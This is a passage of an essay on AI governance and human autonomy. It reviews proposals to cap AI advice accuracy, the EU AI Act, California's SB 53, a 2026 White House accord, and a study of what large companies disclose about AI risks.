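Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice so that people keep learning for themselves and general knowledge doesn't collapse. The proposal follows from their model but would be hard to defend as policy today. If a medical assistant gave correct advice 95% of the time and a regulator held it to 90%, a million consultations would produce 50,000 extra mistakes. Those patients would definitely be harmed, to prevent a collapse that depends on an elasticity nobody has measured.

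A regulator would also have little room for error in a field prone to collapse, and users who wanted better advice could switch to an open-weight model. Limiting the quality of AI advice would be most reasonable where wrong answers do little damage and the purpose is to learn, as in school. But a tutor that gives accurate hints can protect learning there without misleading anyone. Paying people to publish what they learn also seems better, since it would add to general knowledge without making anyone's advice worse.

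### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act does more for autonomy than most AI laws. It bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to push people into decisions that cause significant harm. It also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets welfare benefits. The overseers must be aware that people tend to trust such systems too much. But the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also wouldn't stop an adult from willingly and gradually handing over decisions to an honest, helpful assistant.

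The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* quotes the Act's definition, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on areas including society. The definition excludes effects that nobody could have foreseen. A lawyer could argue that lost autonomy and concentrated power are now foreseeable because so many people have warned of them, but it would be difficult to prove that one company's model causes them. The Act doesn't limit any company's market share, which is a matter for competition law.

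California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so people slowly losing their judgment would not count. The law does take a small step towards dispersing control by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

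In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Good auditing might expose a model with hidden loyalties. But these measures concern how companies supervise themselves, so they do not reduce the companies' market power or directly help users who have stopped thinking for themselves.

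### What the largest companies admit

Saeri and colleagues also examined what companies say about AI risks when few laws require them to say anything. They read 539 public documents from 200 listed companies, made up of the world's 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. An AI model flagged possible mentions of 24 risks, and people checked the results.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%). Only 6% mentioned overreliance on AI, 4% loss of human agency, and 3% inequality and unemployment. None mentioned power centralisation, although the experts in the earlier Delphi study had rated it among the most severe risks. A quarter acknowledged the devaluation of human creativity, a broad category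 that includes homogenisation.

Companies may be addressing risks they don't mention. Of the 100 largest, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks, though rarely in enough detail for the researchers to match it to a particular risk. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. But the 13 developers of general-purpose models among the top 100 said little more than the others about the largest dangers, with two acknowledging misalignment while eleven acknowledged discrimination.

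Power centralisation is absent because companies use annual reports to warn investors about things that could hurt the company, and gaining power over a market is good news for investors. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others chosen for their industry and their role in AI. They note that when Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

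Emissions, though, can be measured in tonnes. Companies could report on concentration almost as precisely, using their market share or the time a customer would need to switch to another supplier, but there is no agreed unit for lost judgment. A company that had to report on it would probably count the employees who had taken a training course, unless regulators asked how well its staff could still do the work without AI.
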